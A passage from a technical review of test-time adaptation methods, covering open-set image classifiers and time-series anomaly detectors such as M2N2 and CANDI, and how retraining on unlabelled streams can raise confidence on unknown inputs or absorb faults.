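A stricter entropy threshold may not help either. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on snowy ImageNet-C images and let it learn only from the lowest-entropy samples in each batch, trying several proportions. Accuracy improved briefly, then fell until the network collapsed. This fits Zhao and colleagues' account, in which learning from even correctly classified samples can lengthen the features of all samples.

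COME therefore changes the objective by adding an "unknown" outcome to the probabilities before computing the entropy, so an input with little evidence for any class can reach low entropy if most of its probability goes to that outcome. It also treats the length of the score vector as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient doesn't directly push the network to scale up all the scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary pretrained network usually gives the leading class far more weight than the unknown outcome. COME keeps the weight of the unknown outcome close to its original value, which limits new overconfidence but does little if the network was already confident about an unknown input.

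### Raising the entropy of suspected unknowns

UniEnt uses the unknown inputs instead of discarding them. It lowers the entropy of the model's predictions for inputs it classifies as known and raises the entropy for the rest, pushing those predictions towards an even split across the classes.

UniEnt separates known from unknown inputs by taking each input's features from the original network and finding their largest cosine similarity to any class's weight vector. It then fits two bell curves to the similarities in the batch and treats inputs that belong to the curve with the higher mean as known. Adaptation cannot corrupt this score because the features come from the original network. However, if an unknown input's original features already point towards a known class, UniEnt treats it as known and makes the network more confident about it.

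On CIFAR-10-C, updating only on suspected known inputs raised AUROC from Tent's 0.654 to 0.818, and also raising the entropy of suspected unknowns brought it to 0.923. Part of the first gain may come from another term in UniEnt's objective, which spreads predictions across the classes. Accuracy on known classes fell from 85.0% to 84.3% with the second change. Some loss is expected, since the method sometimes makes the model less certain about a known input.

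Adaptive entropy-aware optimisation (AEO) makes the choice from the entropy itself. Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025) introduced it in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization*; Fink also co-wrote the TARD study. AEO divides the entropy by its maximum, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and gives each input a weight

$$W=\tanh\big(4\,(H-0.8)\big)$$

AEO's main loss is $-HW$, where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction and $W$ is a weight. If we treat $W$ as fixed during the gradient step, AEO lowers the entropy when it is below 0.8 and raises it when it is above. With seven classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a leading probability of about 52%. An input with an entropy of 0.75 has a weight of only −0.20, so a wrong decision about it has little effect. At 0.3 the weight is −0.96, so if the input is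 from an unknown class, AEO lowers its entropy at nearly full strength when it should raise it.

AEO's networks receive several kinds of input, such as video and sound. AEO also encourages the predictions from these inputs to agree when a sample looks known and to disagree when it looks unknown.

Dong and colleagues tested AEO on recognising actions in video, with equal numbers of clips from known and unknown classes. The kitchen networks had to adapt to new kitchens, and the networks in the table's second row had to adapt between humans, animals and cartoon characters. Each dataset supplied the unknown clips for the other. The table gives AUROC for networks using both video and sound.

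| Test | Frozen | Tent | SAR | OSTTA | UniEnt | AEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 0.659 | 0.519 | 0.628 | 0.533 | 0.783 | 0.856 |
| Humans, animals and cartoons | 0.567 | 0.598 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.634 | 0.725 |
| Corrupted video and sound | 0.648 | 0.544 | 0.582 | 0.657 | 0.765 | 0.822 |
| Humans to cartoons only | 0.225 | 0.473 | 0.487 | 0.584 | 0.319 | 0.570 |

Across all the action-recognition tests, including those with other combinations of inputs, Tent raised average accuracy on known classes from 53.0% to 55.0% but lowered average AUROC from 0.619 to 0.554. AEO raised accuracy to 56.3% and AUROC to 0.768.

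The last row is one of the six moves averaged in the second row, and it shows what happens when the network starts out confident about unknown inputs. The frozen network's AUROC of 0.225 means that it was more confident about the unknown clip in 77.5% of pairs containing one known and one unknown clip. Perhaps real kitchen footage resembled the training videos of humans more than cartoons did. Even Tent brought AUROC closer to 0.5, probably because adaptation raised the network's confidence about the cartoons. AEO reached only 0.570, slightly below OSTTA, and UniEnt did worse than Tent.

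With longer use, AEO got better at separating unknown classes from known ones but worse at classifying the known ones. When the six corruptions in the third row arrived one after another without a reset, its average AUROC was 0.872, up from 0.822 with a reset before each one. Accuracy on known classes fell from 63.9% to 58.7%. Methods that only lower entropy also lost accuracy in this test, so the raised entropy of misjudged known inputs may explain only part of AEO's loss.

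### Better sorting, or a gentler push

Pushing known and unknown inputs in opposite directions does damage whenever the method sorts an input into the wrong group. Zhao and colleagues tested this sorting on streams in which half the inputs came from unknown classes. With the best possible entropy threshold, chosen using the true labels, 76% of inputs were sorted correctly on CIFAR-10-C, 70% on CIFAR-100-C, 60% on Tiny-ImageNet-C and 67% on ImageNet-C, compared with 50% for random guessing. A method in service has no labels for choosing the threshold, and UniEnt's type of filter sorted only 55% correctly on ImageNet-C.

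Their own method, ROSETTA, still lowers the entropy of suspected known inputs, but also turns their feature vectors towards the average for their class. For suspected unknowns, it shortens the feature vectors instead of raising the entropy. Added to Tent on CIFAR-10-C, it reached an AUROC of 0.938, only slightly above the 0.932 of UniEnt+, a version of UniEnt that weights inputs by their probability of being known. On the shift from humans to cartoons, ROSETTA raised AEO's AUROC from 0.603 (in Zhao and colleagues' own run of AEO) to 0.634. ROSETTA also has to sort the inputs first, so it can still mistake a confidently classified unknown for a known input and make the classifier more confident about it.

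*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) introduces UAPA, a method meant to better separate known inputs from unknown ones. Hu, Bian and colleagues point out that a single score is unreliable because a severe shift can leave the network uncertain about known inputs but still confident about some unknown ones. UAPA combines an input's similarity to the known classes, measured with an unadapted copy of the network, with an estimate of how much evidence the adapted network has for any class. On a measure that combines correct classification with rejection of unknown inputs, it beat the strongest earlier methods by 2.1 percentage points on the CIFAR tests and 1.3 on Tiny-ImageNet-C. An unknown input gets through only if both scores are wrong enough, which is less likely than a single score being wrong, but this can still happen when an overconfident network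 maps the input close to a known class.

### Harder unknowns

House numbers look quite unlike cars and birds. Li and Shelhamer repeated the comparison with unknown classes that are harder to distinguish from the known ones. The next table gives AUROC, and in its first three columns half of each batch comes from unknown classes. CIFAR-100-C supplies unknown objects here, and ImageNet-O contains objects outside ImageNet's classes. The last row shows a variant of Tent described below.

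| Method | CIFAR-10-C and house numbers | CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C and corrupted ImageNet-O | Artistic renditions and ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.779 | 0.776 | 0.435 | – |
| Tent | 0.700 | 0.770 | 0.427 | 0.514 |
| OSTTA | 0.745 | 0.776 | 0.430 | 0.509 |
| SoTTA | 0.681 | 0.777 | 0.471 | 0.780 |
| UniEnt | 0.872 | 0.815 | 0.501 | 0.392 |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | 0.830 | 0.814 | 0.452 | 0.566 |

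UniEnt's lead over the frozen network shrank from 0.09 with house numbers to 0.04 with CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, it ranked unknown images no better than chance. Those unknown images came from ImageNet-O, which was deliberately built from images that a standard network classified with high confidence, so it is close to a worst case for any method that relies on confidence. The frozen network's AUROC was already below 0.5 there, so adaptation did not cause the poor ranking.

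On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, UniEnt scored well below Tent, while SoTTA, the weakest method in the first column, scored far above the others. The ranking of methods on CIFAR-10-C is therefore a poor guide to how they rank on other data. Results also depend on the starting network. A vision transformer adapted with SAR reached 0.685 on ImageNet-C when half the images came from unknown classes, compared with 0.410 for SAR on an older network with batch normalisation.

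### When the whole batch is unknown

A new kind of fault would usually fill consecutive batches. Li and Shelhamer simulated this on ImageNet-C by putting one, two or three batches of unknown images between successive batches of known ones. Tent's AUROC was 0.385 with one unknown batch, 0.366 with two and 0.345 with three. It did slightly better when each batch mixed known and unknown images in the same proportions, with an AUROC of 0.427 when half the images were unknown and 0.392 when three-quarters were.

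UniEnt stayed at about 0.50 in all three cases, so it had little room to get worse. Its filter rescales the similarities within each batch to run from 0 to 1 and then fits two curves, so it is likely to label some inputs as known even when the whole batch is unknown. AEO's fixed threshold could mark all of such a batch as unknown, but only if the network is uncertain about every input. Dong and colleagues varied the unknown share from 20% to 80% but did not test batches made up entirely of unknowns. Across that range, the frozen network's combined score was about 20 at both ends and 58 at an even split. This makes the comparison hard to interpret, because a frozen network's accuracy and AUROC should barely depend on the mix.

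### Letting every class lose

Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering their entropy makes the network more confident in one of the classes. Li and Shelhamer's variant of Tent replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, which gives each class an independent probability. If every probability is below 0.5, lowering the entropy pushes them all towards 0, and the network becomes more certain that the input belongs to none of the classes.

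This required only retraining the last layer on the original data beforehand. With house numbers as the unknown class, it raised Tent's AUROC from 0.700 to 0.830 and reduced accuracy on known classes by 0.2 percentage points. But it does not prevent collapse. On ImageNet-C with half the images unknown, accuracy fell to 7%, compared with 15% for the same network without adaptation. If the network assigns an unknown input a probability above 0.5 for any class, adaptation still pushes the input towards that class.

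## Time-series detectors that retrain on what they judge normal

A residual detector has no class probabilities to sharpen, but it can retrain to lower its reconstruction error on incoming readings. Saurav, Gugulothu and colleagues (2018), in *Online anomaly detection with concept drift adaptation using recurrent neural networks*, updated a network on the whole stream, including anomalies. Kim, Park and Choo (2024), in *When Model Meets New Normals*, tried to exclude anomalies with M2N2, a method that retrains only on readings the detector classifies as normal. CANDI, a 2026 reply by another group, also retrains on some readings that raised an alarm but look like false alarms.

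### A running trend and a filtered update

M2N2 starts from an autoencoder trained on healthy data and takes the stream in windows of 5 or 12 readings. For each window, it first updates a running estimate of every sensor's level,

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu+(1-\gamma)\,\hat\mu$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the window's mean and $\gamma$ is the memory, called $g$ in the one-sensor example. M2N2 subtracts $\mu$ from the readings, passes the result through the autoencoder $f$, and adds $\mu$ back to the output. Adding it back makes no difference to the residual:

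$$\big(f(x-\mu)+\mu\big)-x=f(x-\mu)-(x-\mu)$$

A constant offset, whether from a fault or a new operating condition, therefore disappears from the residual once the trend has caught up with it.

M2N2 also updates the trend before it scores the window, so the correction affects even the first faulty readings. With $\gamma=0.6$, the setting for one of the spacecraft recordings, a fault of $6s$ that starts with a new window leaves an offset of $3.6s$ in that window and $2.2s$ in the next. At a threshold of $3s$, the alarm would last only for the first window, which is five readings.

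After scoring the window, M2N2 takes a gradient step on the squared reconstruction error, counting only the readings that scored below the alarm threshold. Kim, Park and Choo leave out flagged readings here because the autoencoder learned from normal data only, so training on anomalies could damage it. They include flagged readings in the trend estimate because many of them will be normal after a large shift. This avoids the lock-out of the one-sensor detector with a selector, but it also lets the trend estimate follow faults.

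### Misses become training data

The selector and the alarm share a threshold, so every reading either raises an alarm or trains the model. If the detector misses an anomaly, it trains on that anomaly in the next update, which lowers the scores of similar readings further.

The pump from the first section has a normal pressure of 5.0 bar and a threshold of 0.10 bar. Wear lowers the pressure by 0.08 bar, which raises no alarm, so the detector trains on the worn readings. If retraining halves the residual to 0.04 bar, a further drop of 0.05 bar brings it to only 0.09 bar, and the detector trains on these readings too. The pressure is now 0.13 bar below its healthy value, and a frozen detector would have raised the alarm. The one-sensor detector missed slow ramps in the same way.

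In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Kim, Park and Choo (2023) list hits and misses for single runs. M2N2 updates on every anomaly it misses, so the lists show how contaminated the updates were. The SWaT data set comes from a water-treatment test plant with 51 sensors and actuators, recorded over seven days of normal operation and four days with simulated attacks. On SWaT, M2N2 trained on 18,357 of the 54,584 anomalous readings. Those 18,357 readings made up about 4.5% of its update data.

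That much contamination did no obvious harm on SWaT. The frozen detector missed more anomalous readings (20,667) than the retrained one but raised fewer false alarms (427 against 1,761). Each detector used its own best threshold. Mao and colleagues later tested whether selectors of this kind would do better if given the true labels.

### Where the gains came from

The next table separates the two parts of M2N2. MSL P-15 is a telemetry recording from the Mars Science Laboratory mission.

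| Version | SWaT AUROC | SWaT AUPRC | MSL P-15 AUROC | MSL P-15 AUPRC | MSL P-15 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.832 | 0.722 | 0.645 | 0.061 | 0.263 |
| Trend only | 0.846 | 0.738 | 0.799 | 0.124 | 0.221 |
| Gradient updates only | 0.888 | 0.778 | 0.640 | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| Both (M2N2) | 0.892 | 0.780 | 0.801 | 0.575 | 0.440 |

On SWaT, nearly all the improvement came from the gradient updates. Kim, Park and Choo set $\gamma$ to 0.99999, so the trend closes only about 31% of a gap over the four-day test and could hardly have contributed much.

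On MSL P-15, the trend accounts for the rise in AUROC, but AUPRC and F1 improved substantially only with both parts. These results are averages over five runs on a recording with just 20 anomalous readings out of 2,856. The full method's F1 varied a lot between runs, with a reported spread of ±0.183.

The F1 of 0.019 for gradient updates alone came from false alarms rather than absorption. In the run listed in the supplement, this version caught 15 of the 20 anomalous readings, compared with the frozen detector's 5. It also flagged 1,535 of the 2,836 normal readings. Raising the threshold to the highest score in the training data would still have left 1,446 false alarms. The frozen detector, with a threshold about a quarter as high, flagged only seven normal readings. The updates therefore greatly raised the scores of about half the normal readings.

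Kim, Park and Choo suggest that the network overfitted to the readings before a trend shift and could not adapt to those after it. The selector would make this worse, because it rejects the new normal readings once they score above the threshold. The failure barely shows in the average AUROC (0.640 against 0.645).

The F1 scores also depend on knowledge that an operator would not have. Kim, Park and Choo gave the frozen detector the threshold with the best F1 on the labelled test data. They set M2N2's threshold at a percentile of its training scores. That percentile ranged from the 87th to the 99.93rd across the data sets, and the supplement lists the percentiles that gave the best F1 on the test data.

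### A weak result on WADI

On WADI, a dataset from a water distribution testbed with 123 sensors, M2N2 raised AUROC from 0.485 to 0.624 and AUPRC from 0.052 to 0.081. Random scores would give an AUPRC of 0.058, and two unadapted networks of other designs reached 0.195 and 0.205. Kim, Park and Choo attribute those networks' better F1 scores to thresholds chosen on the test data, but this cannot explain their higher AUPRC, which does not depend on a threshold.

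In the listed run, M2N2 cut false alarms from the frozen detector's 102,824 to 27,748, but the number of anomalous readings caught also fell, from 8,122 to 3,248. (The supplement's text describes this fall as an increase, which contradicts its own counts.) M2N2's threshold was about 20 times as high as the frozen detector's, so the fall does not show that M2N2 had learned to treat anomalies as normal. The lost detections also mattered less than the counts suggest, because the frozen detector flagged 63% of the normal readings as well as 81% of the anomalous ones.

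### What the trend does to detection

Comparing detectors at different thresholds makes it hard to tell whether adaptation hid any anomalies. But for six data sets, the supplement lists the frozen detector and the trend-only version at the same threshold. The table shows these pairs, ordered by how many readings the trend effectively averages over (the window length divided by $1-\gamma$).

| Data | Trend memory, in readings | Anomalous readings caught, frozen | Caught with trend | False alarms, frozen | False alarms with trend |
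|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 1,200,000 | 34,567 | 34,236 | 3,071 | 713 |
| WADI | 1,200 | 8,122 | 7,861 | 102,824 | 103,781 |
| Server 2-1 | 500 | 189 | 183 | 444 | 348 |
| SMAP T-3 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| MSL P-15 | 12.5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Server 1-4 | 8 | 276 | 187 | 1,186 | 142 |

With a long memory, subtracting the trend removed between 1% and 3% of the detections. With a memory of about ten readings, it removed a third of them on the server and three of five on MSL P-15. This matches the one-sensor arithmetic, although the data sets differ in other ways, and three readings in a single run are very little evidence. On SMAP T-3, a recording from another spacecraft, subtracting the trend removed no detections, but the frozen detector had caught only 2 of the 182 anomalous readings there. Some of the anomalous readings on server 1-4 may also have crossed the threshold only because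 the normality shift had raised all the scores.

Kim, Park and Choo noticed the loss on MSL P-15 themselves. They say that with trend subtraction alone, the detector fails to detect anomalies and is less sensitive than with the full method.

Lowering the threshold can recover the lost detections. On server 1-4, with the threshold cut to about a quarter, the full method caught 353 anomalous readings with 399 false alarms, which is more detections and fewer false alarms than the frozen detector. But the operator would need to know how far to lower it.

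In the paper's discussion, Kim, Park and Choo acknowledge that when a test sample differs greatly from the training data, it is hard to tell whether it is an anomaly or a new kind of normal. They assume that most of the stream is normal and suggest having people label a subset of it.

One of their tests probably violates that assumption. On the 2014–2015 network traffic also used to test ACR, M2N2 raised AUROC from 0.208 to 0.424, which is still worse than random. Another method in the comparison ranked the same traffic almost at random (AUROC 0.493) but had an AUPRC of 0.927, so roughly nine in ten records must have been anomalous, and a running trend would mostly have followed the attacks.

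### CANDI learns from alarms

*CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) criticizes M2N2 for never training on false alarms, although these show most clearly where the model's definition of normal is out of date. It also objects that M2N2 updates every weight in the network, which can overwrite what the network learned from healthy data.

CANDI therefore looks for alarms that are probably false, a procedure that the paper calls false-positive mining. It relies on the latent representation, meaning the numbers in the autoencoder's narrow middle layer. Before deployment, CANDI scores a healthy validation set and sets a threshold $\tau$ that a chosen share of it exceeds, for example 5%. The windows above $\tau$ are known false alarms, and CANDI stores their latent representations as a reference set $R$. During use, a window with score $s_t$ and latent representation $z_t$ qualifies for training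 if

$$s_t>\tau\quad\text{and}\quad \min_{z_r\in R}\,(z_t-z_r)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_t-z_r)<\delta$$

The second condition uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two points are relative to the spread of the healthy data, given by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With one latent number, it would be the difference between the points, measured in standard deviations and squared. The limit $\delta$ is the 5th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are latent numbers.

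CANDI also trains on some windows that raised no alarm. These must lie equally close to validation windows whose scores fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

The limit is looser than "5th percentile" suggests. On server 1-8, 19,256 of 23,690 windows (81%) qualified by one route or the other.

The autoencoder itself stays frozen. CANDI adds one trainable module before it and another after it, and each adds a correction to the signal passing through:

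$$\tilde{x}=x+\tanh(g)\,A(x)$$

Here $A$ is a small network that extracts patterns over time and between sensors, and $g$ is now a learned gate for each sensor. Adaptation changes only $A$ and $g$. Since the encoder is frozen and $z_t$ comes from the original window, adaptation cannot distort the comparison with healthy data, which is an advantage over M2N2. As a slow fault grows, its latent representation may move away from the stored ones, and CANDI would then stop training on it.

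Freezing the autoencoder does not protect the anomaly score, though, because CANDI computes the score after the second module's correction. If the modules learn to reproduce a fault, the residual shrinks just as it would in a fully retrained network. The modules are also not especially small. Kim, Mok and colleagues report in the appendix that the standard version takes 7 MB. The autoencoder in the M2N2 paper, which has the same basic design, took 2.35 MB in a configuration with 55 inputs. A 0.64 MB version of the modules still performed well on server 1-8, with an AUROC of 0.853.

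### How much CANDI improves on M2N2

The table gives AUROC with the threshold $\tau$ set so that either 5% or 0.5% of healthy validation windows exceed it. The servers come from a monitoring dataset with 38 measurements per machine. Kim, Mok and colleagues chose five whose normal behaviour had clearly shifted.

| Data | Frozen | M2N2, 5% | CANDI, 5% | M2N2, 0.5% | CANDI, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
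| SWaT | 0.827 | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.889 |
| Server 1-7 | 0.883 | 0.886 | 0.922 | 0.901 | 0.922 |
| Server 1-8 | 0.719 | 0.772 | 0.867 | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Server 2-1 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.780 | 0.698 | 0.725 |
| Server 2-4 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| Server 3-2 | 0.451 | 0.640 | 0.717 | 0.573 | 0.717 |

CANDI beat M2N2 on every server but not on SWaT. Its lead depends heavily on the threshold. M2N2 trains only on windows below $\tau$, so the low threshold of the 5% setting excludes much of the shifted normal data. On server 1-8, M2N2 trained on only half the windows. At the 0.5% setting, CANDI's lead shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.04 on four of the five servers.

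Kim, Mok and colleagues report that CANDI raises AUROC by up to 14% while using less than 2% of the data, but the two figures appear to come from different versions of CANDI on server 2-1. The full version raised M2N2's AUROC by 14%, from 0.683 to 0.780, but trained on 48% of the windows. A version that trained only on mined alarms used 1.5% of the windows and reached 0.735, a gain of 8%. With three random seeds, even the larger gain was not statistically significant ($p=0.15$).

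Tuning may also have helped. Kim, Mok and colleagues searched over learning rates, starting values for the gate and numbers of update steps, but they do not say which data they used to choose the settings. The validation set described in the paper contains no anomalies, so they could not have used it to measure which settings detect anomalies best. On server 1-8, AUROC ranged from 0.735 to 0.878 across nine combinations of learning rate and gate value, and the lowest is below M2N2's 0.772.

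In a broader test on 200 data sets, CANDI averaged 0.75 AUROC and 0.35 AUPRC, compared with 0.74 and 0.32 for M2N2. CANDI's lead was larger, 0.42 to 0.32, on a variant of AUPRC that tolerates uncertainty about where an anomaly starts and ends.

The added modules matter more than the mining on some data. When CANDI mined false alarms but updated the whole network, AUROC fell below the frozen detector's on SWaT (0.80 against 0.83) and on server 1-8 (0.69 against 0.72). Kim, Mok and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the latent space, which would make the similarity test unreliable. Training on real anomalies could also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. On servers 2-4 and 3-2, mining with whole-network updates did slightly better than the full method.

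### Which faults would pass the test

M2N2's gradient step leaves out every fault that raises an alarm. CANDI can train on such a fault if the fault's latent representation looks healthy, which may be the case for the faults that a residual detector is best at catching.

The two-sensor example from earlier shows why. Flow and pressure each have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.9. A linear autoencoder with one latent number would keep the difference between them, which carries most of the variation, and discard their sum. The residual then depends only on the sum, which has a standard deviation of 0.45 on healthy data.

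Suppose a fault raises both readings by 1. The sum rises by 2, or about 4.5 standard deviations, so the alarm sounds. But neither the difference nor the latent number changes. If the validation set has 4,700 windows, as it does for the servers, the 5% setting stores about 235 known false alarms. Near the middle of the normal range, one of them will almost certainly lie within $\delta$ of the faulty reading. CANDI would then treat the fault as a false alarm and train on it.

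A harmless change can fail the same test. If the pump moves to a flow rate far outside the training range, its latent representation may be far from every stored one, and CANDI will not learn the new condition.

In a deep autoencoder, most faults probably affect the latent representation to some extent, so the test should work better than in the linear case. The counts of selected windows give some idea of how well it works in practice:

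| Data | Mined alarms | Of these, real anomalies | Selected windows without an alarm | Of these, real anomalies | All anomalous windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1-8 | 4,332 | 497 | 14,924 | 178 | 943 |
| Server 2-1 | 310 | 76 | 10,948 | 107 | 1,287 |

On server 1-8, CANDI trained on 675 of the 943 anomalous windows. More than half of all the anomalous windows had raised an alarm that CANDI then classified as probably false.

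About 11.5% of the mined alarms on this server were real, and the F1 score makes it possible to estimate the same share for all alarms. If $a$ is the number of alarms, $t$ the number that are real and $P$ the number of anomalous windows, then $F_1=2t/(a+P)$, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{t}{a}=\frac{F_1}{2}\left(1+\frac{P}{a}\right)$$

CANDI mined 4,332 alarms on server 1-8, so there were at least that many, and at most 943 could have been real. Given these limits and CANDI's F1 of 0.213 on that server, between 12% and 13% of all alarms were real. If the F1 score and the counts refer to the same windows, the similarity test was therefore hardly better than picking alarms at random. For server 2-1, the same limits are too wide to be useful.

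CANDI still improved detection on server 1-8, probably because nearly nine in ten alarms were false, so treating them as normal was usually correct. Kim, Mok and colleagues take this as a sign that CANDI tolerates moderate contamination. But if a fault persists in a machine whose normal behaviour has not shifted, nearly all the alarms would be real. CANDI starts an update once it has gathered 16 windows, and a new window begins with every reading, so a fault that passes the test could trigger an update within 16 readings.

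The alarm sounds before CANDI learns the fault, so someone could intervene. CANDI could hold back the mined windows until an operator has checked them, much as Kim, Park and Choo suggested for a subset of the stream. The operator would have had to check 4,332 windows on server 1-8 but only 310 on server 2-1, from more than two weeks of data. Those 310 windows overlap, so they cover fewer separate incidents.

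## An experiment that removed every labelled anomaly from the updates

CANDI trained on 675 of the 943 anomalous windows from one server and still detected anomalies there better than the frozen model. Keeping anomalies out of the updates may therefore matter less than it seems. To test this, Mao and colleagues used benchmark labels to exclude every known anomaly from the updates, and adaptation still brought no clear improvement in half of their tests.

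### Three copies of one detector

Each test starts with an autoencoder trained on normal data, which takes in 12 consecutive readings at a time. Mao and colleagues ran three copies of it over the same test data:

- The frozen copy never changes.
- The practical copy updates on readings that score below a threshold, much as M2N2 does. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the frozen model's scores on normal data held back from training, and it stays there throughout.
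- The oracle copy updates on every reading that the benchmark labels normal, whatever its score. ("Oracle" is the usual name for a component that receives information it would not have in service.)

The two adapting copies use the same optimiser and learning rate and take one step per window. Both score each window before updating on it, so a fault can lower its own scores only in windows after the one where it first appears.

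The oracle can still drift during a long anomaly. A window with no normal readings adds nothing to the loss, but the optimiser takes its scheduled step anyway. If the optimiser uses momentum from earlier steps, it keeps moving the weights in much the same direction for a while.

Mao and colleagues tested 180 combinations of nine benchmarks, four optimiser settings (two learning rates each for SGD and AdamW) and five random seeds. For each combination, they compared AUPRC with that of the frozen copy, taking the median change if a benchmark covered several machines. They counted a rise of more than 0.005, or half a percentage point, as a clear gain.

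### Ninety settings without a clear gain

Both adapting copies had a clear gain in 27 settings, only the oracle had one in 63, and neither had one in 90. The practical copy never had a clear gain where the oracle had none.

The next table shows how the oracle's AUPRC differed from the frozen copy's, in percentage points. The number of updates is the average length of a test recording divided by 12.

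| Benchmark | Source of the data | Anomalous readings | Updates per recording | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECCO | Water treatment | 1.4% | 10,200 | +44.7 | +12.3 to +58.4 |
| PUMP | Water treatment | 9.4% | 9,200 | +32.8 | +25.0 to +41.3 |
| PSM | Servers | 27.8% | 7,300 | +12.4 | −2.3 to +24.7 |
| SWaT | Water treatment | 12.1% | 37,500 | +12.2 | +7.2 to +15.0 |
| SMD | Servers | 4.2% | 2,100 | +2.1 | 0.0 to +6.1 |
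| MSL | Spacecraft | 10.5% | 230 | 0.0 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| SMAP | Spacecraft | 12.8% | 670 | 0.0 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Genesis | Machinery | 0.4% | 1,000 | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.0 |
| Daphnet | Walking patients | 7.9% | 2,400 | −8.8 | −21.7 to 0.0 |

The outcome depended mostly on the benchmark. GECCO, PUMP and SWaT each gained in all 20 of their settings. Daphnet, Genesis, MSL and SMAP gained in none, and account for 80 of the 90 settings in which neither copy improved. The outcome depended on the optimiser and the seed only for PSM and SMD.

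Most of these 90 settings show no serious harm. The oracle lowered AUPRC in 75 of the 180 settings, but the ranges in the table imply that at least 45 of those drops were 0.72 points or less. Only the Daphnet settings and at most ten PSM settings could have lost more.

The spacecraft detectors may not have changed much, because an average MSL recording allows only about 230 small steps. The four benchmarks with the largest gains also have the most updates. But Mao and colleagues also tried updating once every four windows in 45 of the settings (one optimiser setting across all benchmarks and seeds). GECCO and PUMP then had about as many updates as Daphnet normally gets, and the oracle still had a clear gain in 25 of the 45, as many as with an update every window. With one update every eight windows, the number fell to 20. A shortage of updates could therefore explain MSL, but it is a poor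 explanation for Daphnet.

Adaptation also has little to correct if normal behaviour has not shifted. Kim, Park and Choo found only a marginal gain from M2N2 on credit-card transactions, where the test data closely resembled the training data. They picked one recording each from MSL and SMAP, both with a clear shift. Mao and colleagues drew on both collections in full and took the median, which can stay at zero even if adaptation helps many recordings.

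If adaptation doesn't improve detection, though, that is weak evidence that the data hasn't shifted. In one test of CANDI with a different network, AUROC on server 2-4 was 0.762 both with and without adaptation. Kim, Mok and colleagues suggest that this server's data may have shifted very little. But M2N2 raised AUROC to 0.818 with the same network and server, so improvement was possible.

### How better reconstruction can worsen the ranking

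In all 180 settings, the oracle's updates lowered the reconstruction error on the normal readings they used. Mao and colleagues measured this error immediately before and after each step, on the same readings, and a small gradient step nearly always reduces the error on the data it came from. The result therefore rules out a broken optimiser, but it doesn't show that the model became better at reconstructing later normal readings.

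Even a lasting improvement on normal data would not guarantee better detection. AUPRC depends on whether anomalies score higher than normal readings, and the update loss contains no anomalies, so nothing in it stops their scores from falling too.

Mao and colleagues looked at the readings that are easiest to confuse. Hard normals are the 15% of normal readings with the highest scores from the frozen detector. Boundary anomalies are the 30% of anomalies with the lowest. If $s^F$ is a reading's score from the frozen copy and $s^O$ its score from the oracle copy, the quantity they call selective compression is

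$$\text{SC}=\operatorname*{median}_{\text{hard normals}}\left(s^F-s^O\right)-\operatorname*{median}_{\text{boundary anomalies}}\left(s^F-s^O\right)$$

The first measure is positive when adaptation lowers the scores of hard normals more than those of boundary anomalies. The second, net pair gain, is the change in the share of correctly ordered pairs, counting every pair of one hard normal and one boundary anomaly.

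Suppose a hard normal reading scores 0.9 and a boundary anomaly scores 1.0, and adaptation lowers these scores to 0.7 and 0.5. The network now reconstructs both more accurately, but selective compression is $0.2-0.5=-0.3$, and the normal reading scores higher than the anomaly.

The two-sensor pump from earlier shows how this can happen without any faulty data. While a valve controls the flow, flow and pressure have a correlation of −0.9, so the linear autoencoder keeps only their difference and catches a fault that raises both by 1. Now suppose the plant starts controlling the flow by changing the motor's speed, so that flow and pressure rise and fall together with a correlation of +0.9.

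If the autoencoder retrains on this healthy data, it keeps the sum and discards the difference. If a faulty speed controller then runs the pump too fast and raises both readings by 1, the residual is zero. The detector has learned to treat a fault as normal, although every reading it trained on was healthy. The frozen detector would still detect the fault, but it would also raise false alarms constantly, because the sum now varies more than four times as much as before.

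Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove the general version of this for linear autoencoders. Let the columns of $V$ be the directions that the autoencoder keeps, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Any point $a=cV^\top$ built from those directions comes back unchanged:

$$aVV^\top=cV^\top VV^\top=cV^\top=a$$

The coefficients $c$ can be as large as we like, so a point can lie arbitrarily far from all the training data and still have no residual.

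Nonlinear networks can fail in a similar way. Bouman and Heskes trained one on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched for other images that it reconstructed well. They found one that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Not every network had such blind spots, and some vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next, so a detector might gain or lose them as it adapts. Real faults may rarely fall into one, however, since Bouman and Heskes had to search for their examples.

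In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the results on PUMP were favourable because adaptation strongly lowered the scores of hard normals and mostly preserved those of low-scoring anomalies. On Daphnet, adaptation substantially lowered the scores of anomalies too.

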